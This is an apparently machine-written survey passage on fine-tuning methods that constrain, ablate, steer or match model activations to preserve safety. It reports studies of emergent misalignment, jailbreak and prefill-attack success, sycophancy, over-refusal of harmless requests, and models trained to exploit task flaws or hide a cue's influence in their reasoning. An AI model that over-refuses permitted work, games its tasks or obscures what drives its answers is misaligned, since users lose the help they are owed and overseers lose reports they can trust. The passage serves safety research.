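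In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) examined whether models that keep their refusal direction also keep refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, then German summaries, then science questions. In one version, they mixed in 500 safety examples, made up of 350 refusals of harmful requests and 150 helpful answers to harmless ones. In another, they trained the model to match the original model's output scores on those examples. Neither version constrained the refusal direction directly. The table gives their results for Mistral.

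| Training | Cosine with original direction | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 52.1 | 13.0 |
| Tasks only | 0.74 | 69.6 | 3.9 |
| Tasks + safe answers | 0.72 | 1.0 | 66.4 |
| Tasks + original scores | 0.98 | 46.7 | 18.1 |

The refusal direction moved about equally far in the safest model and the least safe one, so drift alone is a poor indicator of safety. Matching the original scores preserved the direction almost perfectly, but it also preserved most of the original model's willingness to answer harmful requests.

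The Llama results show that the direction can also lose its role in refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recomputed the direction in each model and removed it from the activations. This eliminated 69 per cent of refusals in the original model but only 6 per cent in the model trained on safe answers. In the safe-trained model, the direction still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it may have represented harmfulness, or just the prompts' wording, without controlling refusal. The experiment used a single layer and 60 prompts, and a different direction or layer might still control refusal in that model.

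The last column of the table matters for ProCon and RefusalGuard because neither measured how often its models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Good task scores don't rule out frequent refusals of this kind. Mistral trained on safe answers refused two thirds of such requests, even though its scores on the three tasks were close to those of the other versions. ProCon's safety examples could also cause such refusals.

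Neither group held a random direction or subspace fixed as a control, so some of the protection could come from restricting change in general. The tests with different λ don't rule this out, because a larger weight on a random subspace would also restrict training more.

### Holding a projection and pushing along it

A constraint can tolerate a less accurate direction than a steering target can. To reach the steered target in the two-feature example, training has to move the activation by 2.56 along (2, 1.6), which usually adds caution as well as honesty. To hold the projection, the change u only has to satisfy

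2u_a + 1.6u_b = 0

The model already satisfies the constraint before training, when u is zero, so the constraint adds neither honesty nor caution. Its main drawback is that it limits how the SFT loss can change the combination of the two. Constraining a random direction would be similarly harmless, since it would fix one coordinate out of thousands.

But a constraint on the wrong direction can fail undetected. The equation also holds if honesty falls by 0.8 whenever caution rises by 1. For refusal, training could weaken the decision to refuse while strengthening recognition of harm enough to keep the loss at zero. Penalising several directions separately, as RefusalGuard does, prevents this if the penalised subspace contains both features. Each added direction also leaves the model less freedom to learn the task.

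Keeping a projection fixed also can't add a trait that the original model lacked. Mistral 7B answered half of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning, so a perfect constraint would at best have kept it at that rate.

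## Removing or opposing a direction during fine-tuning

Developers can also edit activations directly while a model trains. They delete the component along an unwanted direction, or add a vector that opposes it, and then compute the ordinary SFT loss. These methods change the forward pass (the computation from input to output) rather than adding a loss term, so they have no weight λ. They still matter for the design of penalties because they show what a model learns when a direction is removed or opposed during training.

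### Concept ablation fine-tuning

In *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) used ablation to control which of several rules a model learns from ambiguous data. They looked for directions that represent unwanted concepts, fine-tuned the model with those directions ablated in every forward pass, and used the trained model without the ablation. They called this method concept ablation fine-tuning in a longer paper the same year.

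For a direction v̂ of length one, ablation replaces the activation h with

h̃ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

The later layers then receive the same input regardless of the original value of h·v̂. The SFT loss therefore has no gradient along v̂ at that layer, so it does not train the model to raise or lower that component. To remove several directions, a developer subtracts the projection onto the whole subspace they span. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula. Subtracting a separate projection for each direction would remove any overlap between them more than once.

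Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on two tasks where they knew both the intended rule and the unwanted one. The training data for one task contained a spurious correlation with gender. In the second task, called double multiple choice, each prompt contained two questions, and the model had to learn to answer the intended one and ignore the other. If both questions always have the same correct letter during training, for example, a model can achieve the same loss by answering either question.

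Casademunt and colleagues ablated sparse autoencoder latents that represented the unwanted concept. In the gender task, this eliminated the model's reliance on the spurious correlation, and the model performed well on data where the correlation no longer held. In double multiple choice, the method succeeded in 10 of 16 scenarios, although they report 12 in another version of the abstract. These tests provide unusually direct evidence about what a model learned, because examples where the two rules give different answers show which rule it follows. In the scenarios where the method failed, knowing the unwanted rule wasn't enough to remove it.

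In a similar experiment on a clinical prediction model, *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) compares blocking latents related to artefacts in the data with blocking the same number of latents related to mortality. Blocking the artefact latents improved predictions, and blocking the mortality latents made them worse. Blocking mortality latents is a more informative control than blocking a random direction, since both sets contained features that the model could use.

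### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a broader set of 48. When the training prompts presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

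Many later studies use the same scoring rule. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Emergent misalignment varies widely between models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites a replication attempt that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models.

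*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that concept ablation fine-tuning reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. For the Qwen model, Casademunt and colleagues identified the directions to ablate using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.

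The developer has to fine-tune a misaligned model first, because the method finds its directions by comparing that model with the original. Someone then has to inspect the directions and choose which to remove. Nadaf points out that ablating the leading components without this inspection removed the misalignment but also prevented the model from learning the intended task, evidently because those components contained both. Adding 100 benign examples to the training data worked as well as the ablation, so the method is most useful when a developer can't change the data.

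### Opposite results in Qwen2.5

Drake and Eberstadt replaced the inspected components with a single mean-difference direction. This direction is the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned responses from models that had become misaligned through LoRA training on insecure code. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA while ablating the direction in a band of late layers, and turned the ablation off for testing.

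The table gives the percentage of answers to general questions that were misaligned and the percentage of the model's code that was insecure. Inoculation prompting adds a statement to the training prompts, in this case that the insecure code is a legitimate security exercise.

| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 4.75 | 27.8 |
| Random direction ablated | 4.4 | 10.4 |
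| Misalignment direction ablated | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 0.0 | 9.7 |

The two ablation results correspond to about 35 and 13 misaligned answers out of 800 per model. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in sampling the answers, but each figure comes from one training run, and elsewhere in the paper ordinary LoRA has a rate of 3.4 per cent. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the model kept the coding behaviour, because 8.0 per cent is close to the random control's 10.4. But both rates are far below the 27.8 per cent for ordinary training, so ablating even a random direction seems to have interfered with the task.

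Their other main experiment had the opposite result. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and, during training, steered its activations away from a misalignment direction. The average rate of misaligned answers rose from 24.2 per cent without steering to 49.7 per cent with it, and the increase was 23 to 27 percentage points in each of three runs with different random seeds. Steering with random vectors of the same length gave rates of 15.5 to 19.4 per cent, below the rate without steering in every run. The increase therefore depended on the direction. Weaker steering away from the same direction caused a smaller increase.

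There is reasonable evidence that these directions are related to misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt added one to a different model that shared only its pretraining with the source, and 2.8 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. But the directions for different kinds of harmful data were less alike than they first appeared. The directions for financial and sports advice had a cosine similarity of 0.57, which fell to 0.04 once the researchers corrected for directions in which all activations vary a lot. After the same correction, the most similar pair of directions, those for code and medical advice, had a similarity of 0.27.

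Removing the direction for code from a finished medical-advice model did not reduce its misalignment, but removing the model's own direction did. A developer who extracts a "misalignment direction" from one dataset therefore can't assume using it will protect a model trained on another.

### The loss-shortcut account

Drake and Eberstadt explain the two results by how the direction affects the training loss. To write insecure code, a model can learn a new narrow skill or express a harmful tendency it already has. A low-rank update has little capacity for a new skill, so expressing the existing tendency is an easier way to lower the loss. If a developer blocks that tendency, the model has to learn the narrow skill instead.

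On this account, openly harmful data such as bad medical advice is different because learning the advice itself brings the model close to general harmfulness, even when training can change every weight. The learned solution is spread over many directions, and training compensates when a developer opposes one. Blocking a direction would therefore help only when that direction is a shortcut.

The effect of capacity supports the first half of this account. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 10.4 per cent of the time at LoRA rank 1, 1.3 per cent at rank 64, and about 0.3 per cent with full fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the change in activations and the misalignment direction fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to −0.10 with full fine-tuning. However, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed little misalignment at any rank, and GPT-4o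 does become misaligned after full fine-tuning on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may be closer to general harmfulness in GPT-4o, but they could not measure this.

To test the idea of a shortcut more directly, they measured how the loss on the training answers changed as they steered the model along the direction. A negative slope means steering towards misalignment makes the training answers more likely. Before fine-tuning, the slope was −0.52 for insecure code, −0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, it was only −0.004, which they take to mean that the narrow skill had made the shortcut unnecessary.

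The secure-code slope is a problem for this reading because it is about 70 per cent as large as the insecure-code slope, yet LoRA training on secure code did not make the model misaligned. Most of the insecure-code slope may therefore reflect something that both kinds of code share, such as a change in style, with only the difference of 0.15 specific to the insecure examples.

Drake and Eberstadt also measured the slope after full fine-tuning on other data. The table gives its size, ignoring the sign.

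| Training data | Size of slope after training | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4 |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9 |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7 |

The datasets rank in the same order in both columns. With only four datasets, this would happen by chance one time in 24, and each row comes from a single training run. A developer also can't use the ranking to predict when blocking a direction will work, because the slope is largest for bad medical advice, the kind of data for which opposing the direction backfired.

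Model size complicates the comparison further. Steering backfired in the 7-billion-parameter model, where the slope after medical training was only 0.013. Its slope on insecure code was also close to the random baseline. Drake and Eberstadt argue that medical training can produce misalignment without the shortcut. That is possible, but then the slope doesn't explain why training compensated so strongly.

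### Ablation and signed steering

Nadaf's simpler explanation is that ablation and steering away are different operations. Ablation sets the component along a direction to zero, so repeating it has no further effect. Steering away subtracts a fixed amount, which can make the component strongly negative. Training can then lower the loss by pushing the component back up.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation, m, represents misalignment and the second, s, represents a task-specific skill. The activation starts at (1, 1), and the SFT loss is (m + s − 4)², so increasing either coordinate lowers the loss at first. The weights can shift both coordinates equally easily. The table shows the result of training until the loss is zero and then switching off the edit.

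| Edit during training | Edited activation at the start | Shift learned by the weights | Activation without the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Ablate m | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (1, 4) |
| Steer away from m by 2 | (−1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Steer towards m by 2 | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

Ablation holds m at zero while the model computes the loss, so training changes only s. When the ablation ends, m returns to its original value of 1. Steering away lowers the sum of the coordinates to zero, and training raises both to compensate. The weights keep this increase when the steering stops, so m ends at 3, higher than after ordinary training.

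KL-then-steer varies the sign of its vector to prevent the same kind of compensation. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a related effect in preference training. Steering the preferred responses with a refusal vector during training made the vector less effective afterwards. Steering the rejected responses instead worked better.

The last row of the table corresponds to preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. Kaczér and colleagues describe it as adding the undesirable trait during training so that the gradients don't push the weights towards it. In the example, the steered activation already fits the data, so the weights learn neither the trait nor the skill. This may be why steering towards the direction didn't produce misalignment when Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter model on code.

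Ablation has its own side effect. In the example, s grows to replace m during training, so when m returns afterwards, m + s is 5 rather than the 4 the data called for. Fixing m at its usual value of 1 during training would give m = 1 and s = 3. *Centered Ablation* (2026) discusses a similar run-time method, which sets a component to its average on harmless prompts rather than to zero. Ablation may also have little effect. Llama 3.2 3B still began 86 per cent of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal after researchers ablated its refusal direction.

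The example leaves out much of what happens in a real network, but it raises a difficulty for the loss-shortcut account. Steering away from m backfires because m helps lower the loss. By this reasoning, steering away from the direction should also backfire for insecure code, where Drake and Eberstadt consider the direction a shortcut.

### Ablation on openly harmful advice

Nadaf's experiments show that ablation can prevent misaligned answers when the training data is openly harmful, at least with LoRA. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice while ablating up to four directions at each of three middle layers. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while ablating a random subspace of the same rank left them at 27.5 per cent. On extreme-sports advice, ablation reduced the rate from 25.9 per cent to zero.

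Unlike Casademunt and colleagues, Nadaf extracted the directions before training any misaligned model. Nadaf ran the original model on the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing a "dangerously reckless" writer and once after one describing a "carefully cautious" writer. Even with identical responses, the contrast could represent recklessness more than general misalignment, and the model was later trained to give reckless financial advice.

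The ablated model did not learn the bad advice either. Nadaf had planned to count the method as selective only if the share of in-character answers to financial questions stayed within five points of its original 90.2 per cent, but it fell to zero. This measure uses the same alignment score as the main result, so anything that makes all answers more aligned will lower it. It is therefore unclear whether ablation separated the narrow behaviour from the broad one or prevented both. The random control is also weak because it removes the same number of directions but probably much less of the activation.

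The directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with a direction for the model's normal assistant behaviour, so ablating them might have damaged that behaviour. This overlap doesn't explain the result, because misalignment still stayed at zero when Nadaf removed the overlap from the directions before ablating them.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

The three main experiments differ in more than the operation.

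| Operation during training | Training data | Training method | Parameters | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Insecure code | LoRA | 32 billion | 4.75 → 1.6 |
| Ablation | Risky financial advice | LoRA | 14 billion | 27.7 → 0.0 |
| Steering away | Bad medical advice | Full fine-tuning | 7 billion | 24.2 → 49.7 |

Nadaf's result makes it less likely that openly harmful data alone causes the reversal. But the experiment that backfired also used full fine-tuning and a smaller model. To rule out full fine-tuning as the cause, Nadaf cites a test by Drake and Eberstadt, who fully fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. Ablating the misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent. However, they ablated it after training, so the model could not compensate during training.

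The missing experiment would ablate the direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, using the same 7-billion-parameter model, direction, layers and seeds as the steering runs, with random directions as a control. If misalignment falls, the choice between ablation and steering explains the difference; if it rises, the loss-shortcut account is more likely. It would also help to steer away from the direction during LoRA training on insecure code, where the loss-shortcut account predicts less misalignment and the two-dimensional example predicts more.

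Both experiments should also measure the component along the direction after switching off the edit. If training compensated for the steering, this component should be higher than after ordinary training. For now, Nadaf's explanation seems more likely, because it requires fewer assumptions about the data and accounts for the reversal with simple arithmetic.

### Designing a penalty

A penalty changes the loss rather than the forward pass, so the weights don't learn to compensate for something that disappears when training ends, as they do with steering. The failure of steering away is therefore no reason to expect that penalising the same component would backfire. In the two-dimensional example, adding λ(m − 1)² to the SFT loss makes (1, 3) the best solution for any positive λ. With a small λ, though, training first raises both coordinates and brings m back down only slowly, so a short run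 could end with m still too high.

A penalty can also fail if training finds another way to produce the same behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied this in *BLOCK-EM*, using a penalty on sparse-autoencoder latents in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for latents whose activity differed between the original model and one made misaligned by fine-tuning on bad financial advice. From these they chose 20 that, when used for steering, could induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one.

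Let z_k be the activity of latent k in the model being trained and z⁰_k its activity in the original. The set K⁺ contains latents that increase with misalignment, and K⁻ those that decrease. Averaged over training examples and answer tokens, the penalty is

L_block = Σ_{k∈K⁺} max(0, z_k − z⁰_k)² + Σ_{k∈K⁻} max(0, z⁰_k − z_k)²

L = L_SFT + λ·L_block

The penalty applies only when a latent moves in the direction associated with misalignment, so training can still move it the other way. Ablating the latent would block movement in both directions and also remove what it contributed to the original model.

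Ordinary fine-tuning on the financial data made 40 per cent of general answers misaligned. Setting λ to 1,000 lowered this to 21 per cent. Setting it to 100,000 lowered it to 2.8 per cent but left 12 per cent of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one allowed the penalty to reduce misalignment from 38 to 3 per cent with almost no extra incoherence, which suggests that the later layers had been adapting to the penalty.

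Penalising random latents instead, or those whose activity had changed most, reduced misalignment only partially or not at all. A latent's activity can change greatly alongside misalignment without influencing it, and the steering tests check for that influence. Penalising the same 20 latents also worked when the researchers trained on other kinds of harmful data. Over six domains, misalignment fell by an average of 93 per cent, and performance on the trained task by about 4 per cent. This transfer contrasts with the mostly distinct directions that Drake and Eberstadt found in Qwen.

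But misalignment returned when training continued beyond one epoch, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the later layers. It disappeared again when they replaced the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model, so the harmful signal was already present at that layer in a form the penalty didn't cover. They searched again and found other latents there that could steer misalignment, and penalising both sets together kept the rate lower. Chen, Arditi and colleagues had a similar problem when they penalised the projection along a trait direction. Nadaf quotes their explanation that the model came to represent the trait "using alternative directions in the activation space".

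Ablation may be harder to get around than a penalty. After two epochs, Nadaf's ablated model gave misaligned answers only 0.024 per cent of the time, compared with 25.3 per cent for ordinary training. But that model had not learned the bad advice, whereas the models in *BLOCK-EM* had, so comparing them doesn't establish that ablation is better than a penalty at preventing misalignment while still letting a model learn the advice.

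Nadaf also tried keeping weight updates from writing along the unwanted directions, without ablating the activations. This had almost no effect, with 26.6 per cent of answers misaligned compared with 26.7 per cent without the constraint. These runs trained fewer weight matrices than the ablation runs, but the constraint plausibly failed for a more general reason. Even if no update writes along a direction, the original weights can still do so when their inputs change. A penalty on activations would apply to the resulting change along the direction, whichever weights produced it.

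## Consistency training: the model's own activations as the target

Unlike most of the methods so far, consistency training doesn't need someone to extract a direction before training. It trains the model to process a prompt with a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong guess at the answer, like the same prompt without the cue. Chua and colleagues introduced a token-level version in 2024, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The model first answers the clean prompt, and SFT then trains it to give the same answer to the cued prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) added an activation-level version, Activation Consistency Training (ACT).

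### The activation loss

Let x be the clean prompt and x′ the cued prompt. As before, h is the activation of the model being trained, and h₀ is the activation of the frozen original.

L_ACT = average over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(x′) − sg[h₀(x)]‖²

The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat the clean activation as a constant. Without it, training could lower the loss by moving the clean activation toward the cued one, which would spread the cue's effect to prompts without a cue.

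The target equals h₀(x′) plus the difference h₀(x) − h₀(x′), which acts as a steering vector with a separate value for every prompt, layer and token. Averaging this difference over many pairs would give a mean-difference direction. ACT skips the averaging, so it doesn't require that removing a cue shift every activation in the same way.

To compare activations, a developer must decide which tokens in the two prompts correspond. Suppose the clean prompt asks for 2 + 2 and gives two options, and the cued prompt begins with a sentence about which option a maths expert would choose. Irpan and colleagues compare only the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts, here the whole question, because comparing all positions had made training unstable. If the cue comes at the end instead, the shared run shrinks to the few formatting tokens that close the prompt.

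Before training, they tested whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on cued prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts, at every layer and prompt token. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent. Overwriting a single layer gave only 65 per cent, so they applied the loss to all layers.

### Results against token-level training

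The table compares the two losses. The sycophancy columns give the percentage of questions on which the model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested. The jailbreak columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded on one benchmark, ClearHarm.

| Model | Sycophancy avoided: original | BCT | ACT | Jailbreaks: original | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 54.4 | 2.1 | 16.9 |
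| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.3 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |

The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but BCT stopped far more jailbreaks. ACT caused fewer needless refusals. On one set of 105 harmless requests that look suspicious, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98 per cent before training, 95 per cent after ACT and 73 per cent after BCT.

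Irpan and colleagues also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash with both losses, one of the few direct tests of combining SFT with an activation-level loss. Averaged over two benchmarks, jailbreaks succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time with both losses, 5.7 per cent with BCT alone and 38.1 per cent with ACT alone. The model trained with both losses answered about as many harmless requests as the one trained with BCT alone. The weights were 1 for BCT and 0.0001 for ACT, so the BCT loss may have dominated. When they tracked both losses in Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between clean and cued activations, and ACT barely lowered BCT's cross-entropy loss. The two methods therefore seem to reduce sycophancy in different ways.

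### Matching MLP states and attention weights

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, moved the comparison to two other places in each layer. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) uses the vector z inside the MLP, just after its activation function:

L_MLPCT = average over layers and shared tokens of 1 − cos(z(x′), z₀(x))

This target comes from the same text, unlike the single steering vector in the first section's cosine loss, so matching the target's direction preserves information about that text. Training changes only the attention weights, so the frozen MLP can reach its target only if attention passes it different inputs.

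Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares where each attention head gets its information. For each token, a head assigns non-negative weights to that token and the earlier ones, and the weights sum to one. They form a probability distribution, so a divergence applies directly. Gautam and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions a and b with their midpoint m = (a + b)/2:

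JSD(a ‖ b) = ½ KL(a ‖ m) + ½ KL(b ‖ m)

L_AttCT = average over layers, heads and shared tokens of JSD(A₀(x) ‖ A(x′))

Here A holds one head's attention weights for one token. For a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.5), KL(b ‖ a) is infinite because a gives zero weight to the second position, while b gives it 0.5. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares a and b with their midpoint, (0.75, 0.25), and equals 0.22. This divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, so a few mismatched heads can't overwhelm the loss.

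Gautam and colleagues trained five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They measured bias as how much more often a model chose the suggested answer with the cue than without it. The first two result columns show the percentage of this bias that remained after training. The next column shows agreement with users' opinions on a separate set of questions, where 50 per cent means no sycophancy. The last column shows successful attacks on ClearHarm.

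| Training | Bias left, held-out questions | Bias left, MMLU | Agreement with opinions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 90 | 35 |
| BCT | 78 | 95 | 78 | 36 |
| ACT | 4 | 3 | 80 | unclear |
| MLPCT | 19 | 10 | 84 | 37 |
| AttCT | 2 | 9 | 84 | 27 |

The activation losses nearly eliminated the bias on multiple-choice questions but had much less effect on agreement with opinions, so the models had mostly learned to ignore one kind of cue. The paper gives a jailbreak figure for ACT but also says that ACT was not evaluated on jailbreaks. AttCT improved results on average, but Qwen3-4B got worse, complying with 6 per cent of ClearHarm requests before training and 27 per cent afterwards.

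BCT did much worse here than in Irpan and colleagues' experiments, even in the same Gemma 3 models. Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and BCT may have been undertrained in the later comparison, so the table is only weak evidence that activation losses beat token-level training, though it is good evidence that they can work.

In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine version of MLPCT removed 87 per cent of the bias, while the version using squared error on normalised vectors removed 33 per cent. Gautam and colleagues attribute the gap to information lost by normalising. But the squared distance between two vectors of length one is twice their cosine distance, so if they scaled each vector to length one, both losses discard the same information. The gap would then have to come from how they scaled or averaged the loss.

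Training seems to produce a direction even though nobody extracts one beforehand. In Gemma 3 4B, the average changes that ACT, MLPCT and AttCT made to the middle layer's MLP output had a cosine similarity of about 0.79 with one another. BCT's change was nearly orthogonal to them.

### When the shared tokens come first

An activation loss can work only if the altered text affects the activations on the shared tokens. Language models process text from left to right, so a cue changes the activations on the question only if it comes before the question.

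Activation consistency training cannot defend against prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. The clean and attacked inputs share only the user's request, which comes before that opening, so the activations on it are identical in both. The loss is therefore zero before training starts and gives no useful gradient.

Gautam and colleagues measured how much a prefill raised compliance on 50 harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was 52 percentage points before training, 50 after ACT and 46 after AttCT. In Gemma 3 27B, it was 36 points before training, 36 after AttCT and 80 after ACT. A loss that starts at its minimum should not have caused the jump to 80, so something else in the training run was presumably responsible. BCT reduced the increase to zero in both models. It trained the model to predict, at every point in the prefill, the first token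 it would have produced in answer to the clean request. A small extra loss on refusal examples also helped define the right behaviour. MLPCT reached zero too, but only in combination with BCT.

The activation losses also failed on distress-like responses. Gautam and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a task and rejected its answer 20 times with neutral messages such as "I don't think that's right, try again". A judge model rated each response for distress from 0 to 10, and scores of 5 or more counted as high. The control in the second row is ordinary instruction tuning on a similar number of examples.

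| Training | High distress at turn 20, general tasks (%) | High distress at turn 20, puzzles (%) | Average score, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 89.3 | 4.50 |
| Instruction tuning | 78.4 | 46.7 | 3.20 |
| BCT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.54 |
| ACT | 89.6 | 86.7 | 5.31 |
| MLPCT | 88.8 | 94.7 | 5.87 |
| AttCT | 84.8 | 90.7 | 6.11 |

All three activation losses increased distress on general tasks and raised the average distress score on puzzles. Instruction tuning also increased distress on general tasks, so fine-tuning of any kind may account for part of that rise. It can't explain the rise on puzzles, where instruction tuning reduced distress.

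The order of the text is again a problem. The clean prompt contains only the task, which also comes first in the long conversation, so the later rejections can't affect the task's activations. To avoid a trivially zero loss, the researchers extended the comparison to the model's latest answer and the user's latest rejection. The clean prompt contains neither, so those tokens have no proper counterpart, and training could lower the loss without making the model any calmer.

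Gautam and colleagues add that the losses treat every coordinate alike, while distress may occupy only a few directions. That may contribute, but the same would be true of sycophancy, where these losses worked, so the missing counterparts are a better explanation.

BCT had an easier task because its training data contained calm answers, some of them rewritten by another model to suit the conversation. As a side effect, BCT lowered the model's alignment score from 78 to 48 out of 100 on prompts that asked a question and then gave biographical facts about a figure such as Hitler. The activation-trained models scored close to the original model or slightly above it. The effect on jailbreaks is unclear because the paper reports 0.87 as the model's refusal rate in one place and as the attackers' success rate in another.

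### Choosing the paired prompts

With consistency training, we need to ask how the two prompts differ rather than what a direction represents, because the model learns to ignore every difference between them, including any that should matter.

Biographical facts placed before a question can lead a model to answer as the person they describe. Gautam and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200 pairs of prompts in which only the altered prompt contained facts about Hitler. They then tested it with 32 facts about each of 24 harmful and 20 benign figures. They measured adoption, the percentage of answers given as the person described, and alignment, scored out of 100.

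| Training | Adoption, harmful | Alignment, harmful | Adoption, benign | Alignment, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 11 | 97 | 90 |
| BCT | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| ACT | 39 | 69 | 49 | 96 |
| MLPCT | 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| AttCT | 49 | 49 | 52 | 98 |

BCT and MLPCT were meant to teach the model not to become Hitler, but they taught it to adopt no persona at all. BCT on facts about Gandhi gave the same result. A user could no longer have the model play Einstein for a physics class. Suppressing the persona also didn't restore the model's ordinary behaviour. MLPCT lowered alignment with benign figures from 90 to 60, and all 20 figures received exactly 60, which suggests a single stock response.

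Even a user's guess at an answer combines pressure to agree with some evidence, because users are sometimes right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and a reinforcement learning method. Before training, on questions they got wrong without a cue, the models followed both correct and incorrect cues more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and the drop for correct cues was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for incorrect ones.

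This is expected from a loss that is lowest when the cue has no effect. Changing the training answers didn't solve the problem, though. Even with the correct answer as BCT's target whenever the cue was right, the model lost about as much of its response to correct cues as to incorrect ones. The change mostly weakened BCT's effect on both.

The benefit also depended on the cue's position. Training always put the cue before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow incorrect cues. Left-to-right processing probably explains part of this, since a changed response to the question's tokens can't block a cue that comes after them. But BCT also became less effective, and it worked on cues at the end only after training with cues in four positions. Developers should therefore vary the cue's position in both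 training and testing.

Consistency training also depends on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only examples in which the model refused the clean request. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) instead started with models they had deliberately made misaligned. In the sycophantic models, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0, though the direction of BCT's effect varied between runs. Their explanation is that these models often gave sycophantic answers to clean prompts already. This better explains why training failed to help than why sycophancy rose.

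Consistency training didn't always make bad starting behaviour worse. In models trained to exploit flaws in their tasks, ACT reduced this behaviour by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Both reduced emergent misalignment by about 17 points. In one of the prompt pairs for emergent misalignment, however, both prompts ask what to do with a small emergency fund, and the altered one adds that the user is willing to take significant risks. A good financial adviser would take that into account, but a model that perfectly matched its behaviour on the clean prompt would ignore it.

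Clean answers can also carry a correlated feature, since they never mention a cue. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that BCT made models less likely to mention the cue even when it still changed their answer, which makes the remaining bias harder to spot in the model's reasoning. Their alternative, which was also the reinforcement learning method in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, matches only how often the model chooses the suggested answer with and without the cue. Suppose it does so in 40 per cent of its responses with the cue and 5 per cent without. A response with the cue then gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21 if it chooses the suggested answer, and 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on whether the response mentions the cue. Models trained this way mostly kept mentioning it, although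 one mentioned the training cue less often. The method needs many samples, with 128 responses to each version of every question.

### On-policy consistency training

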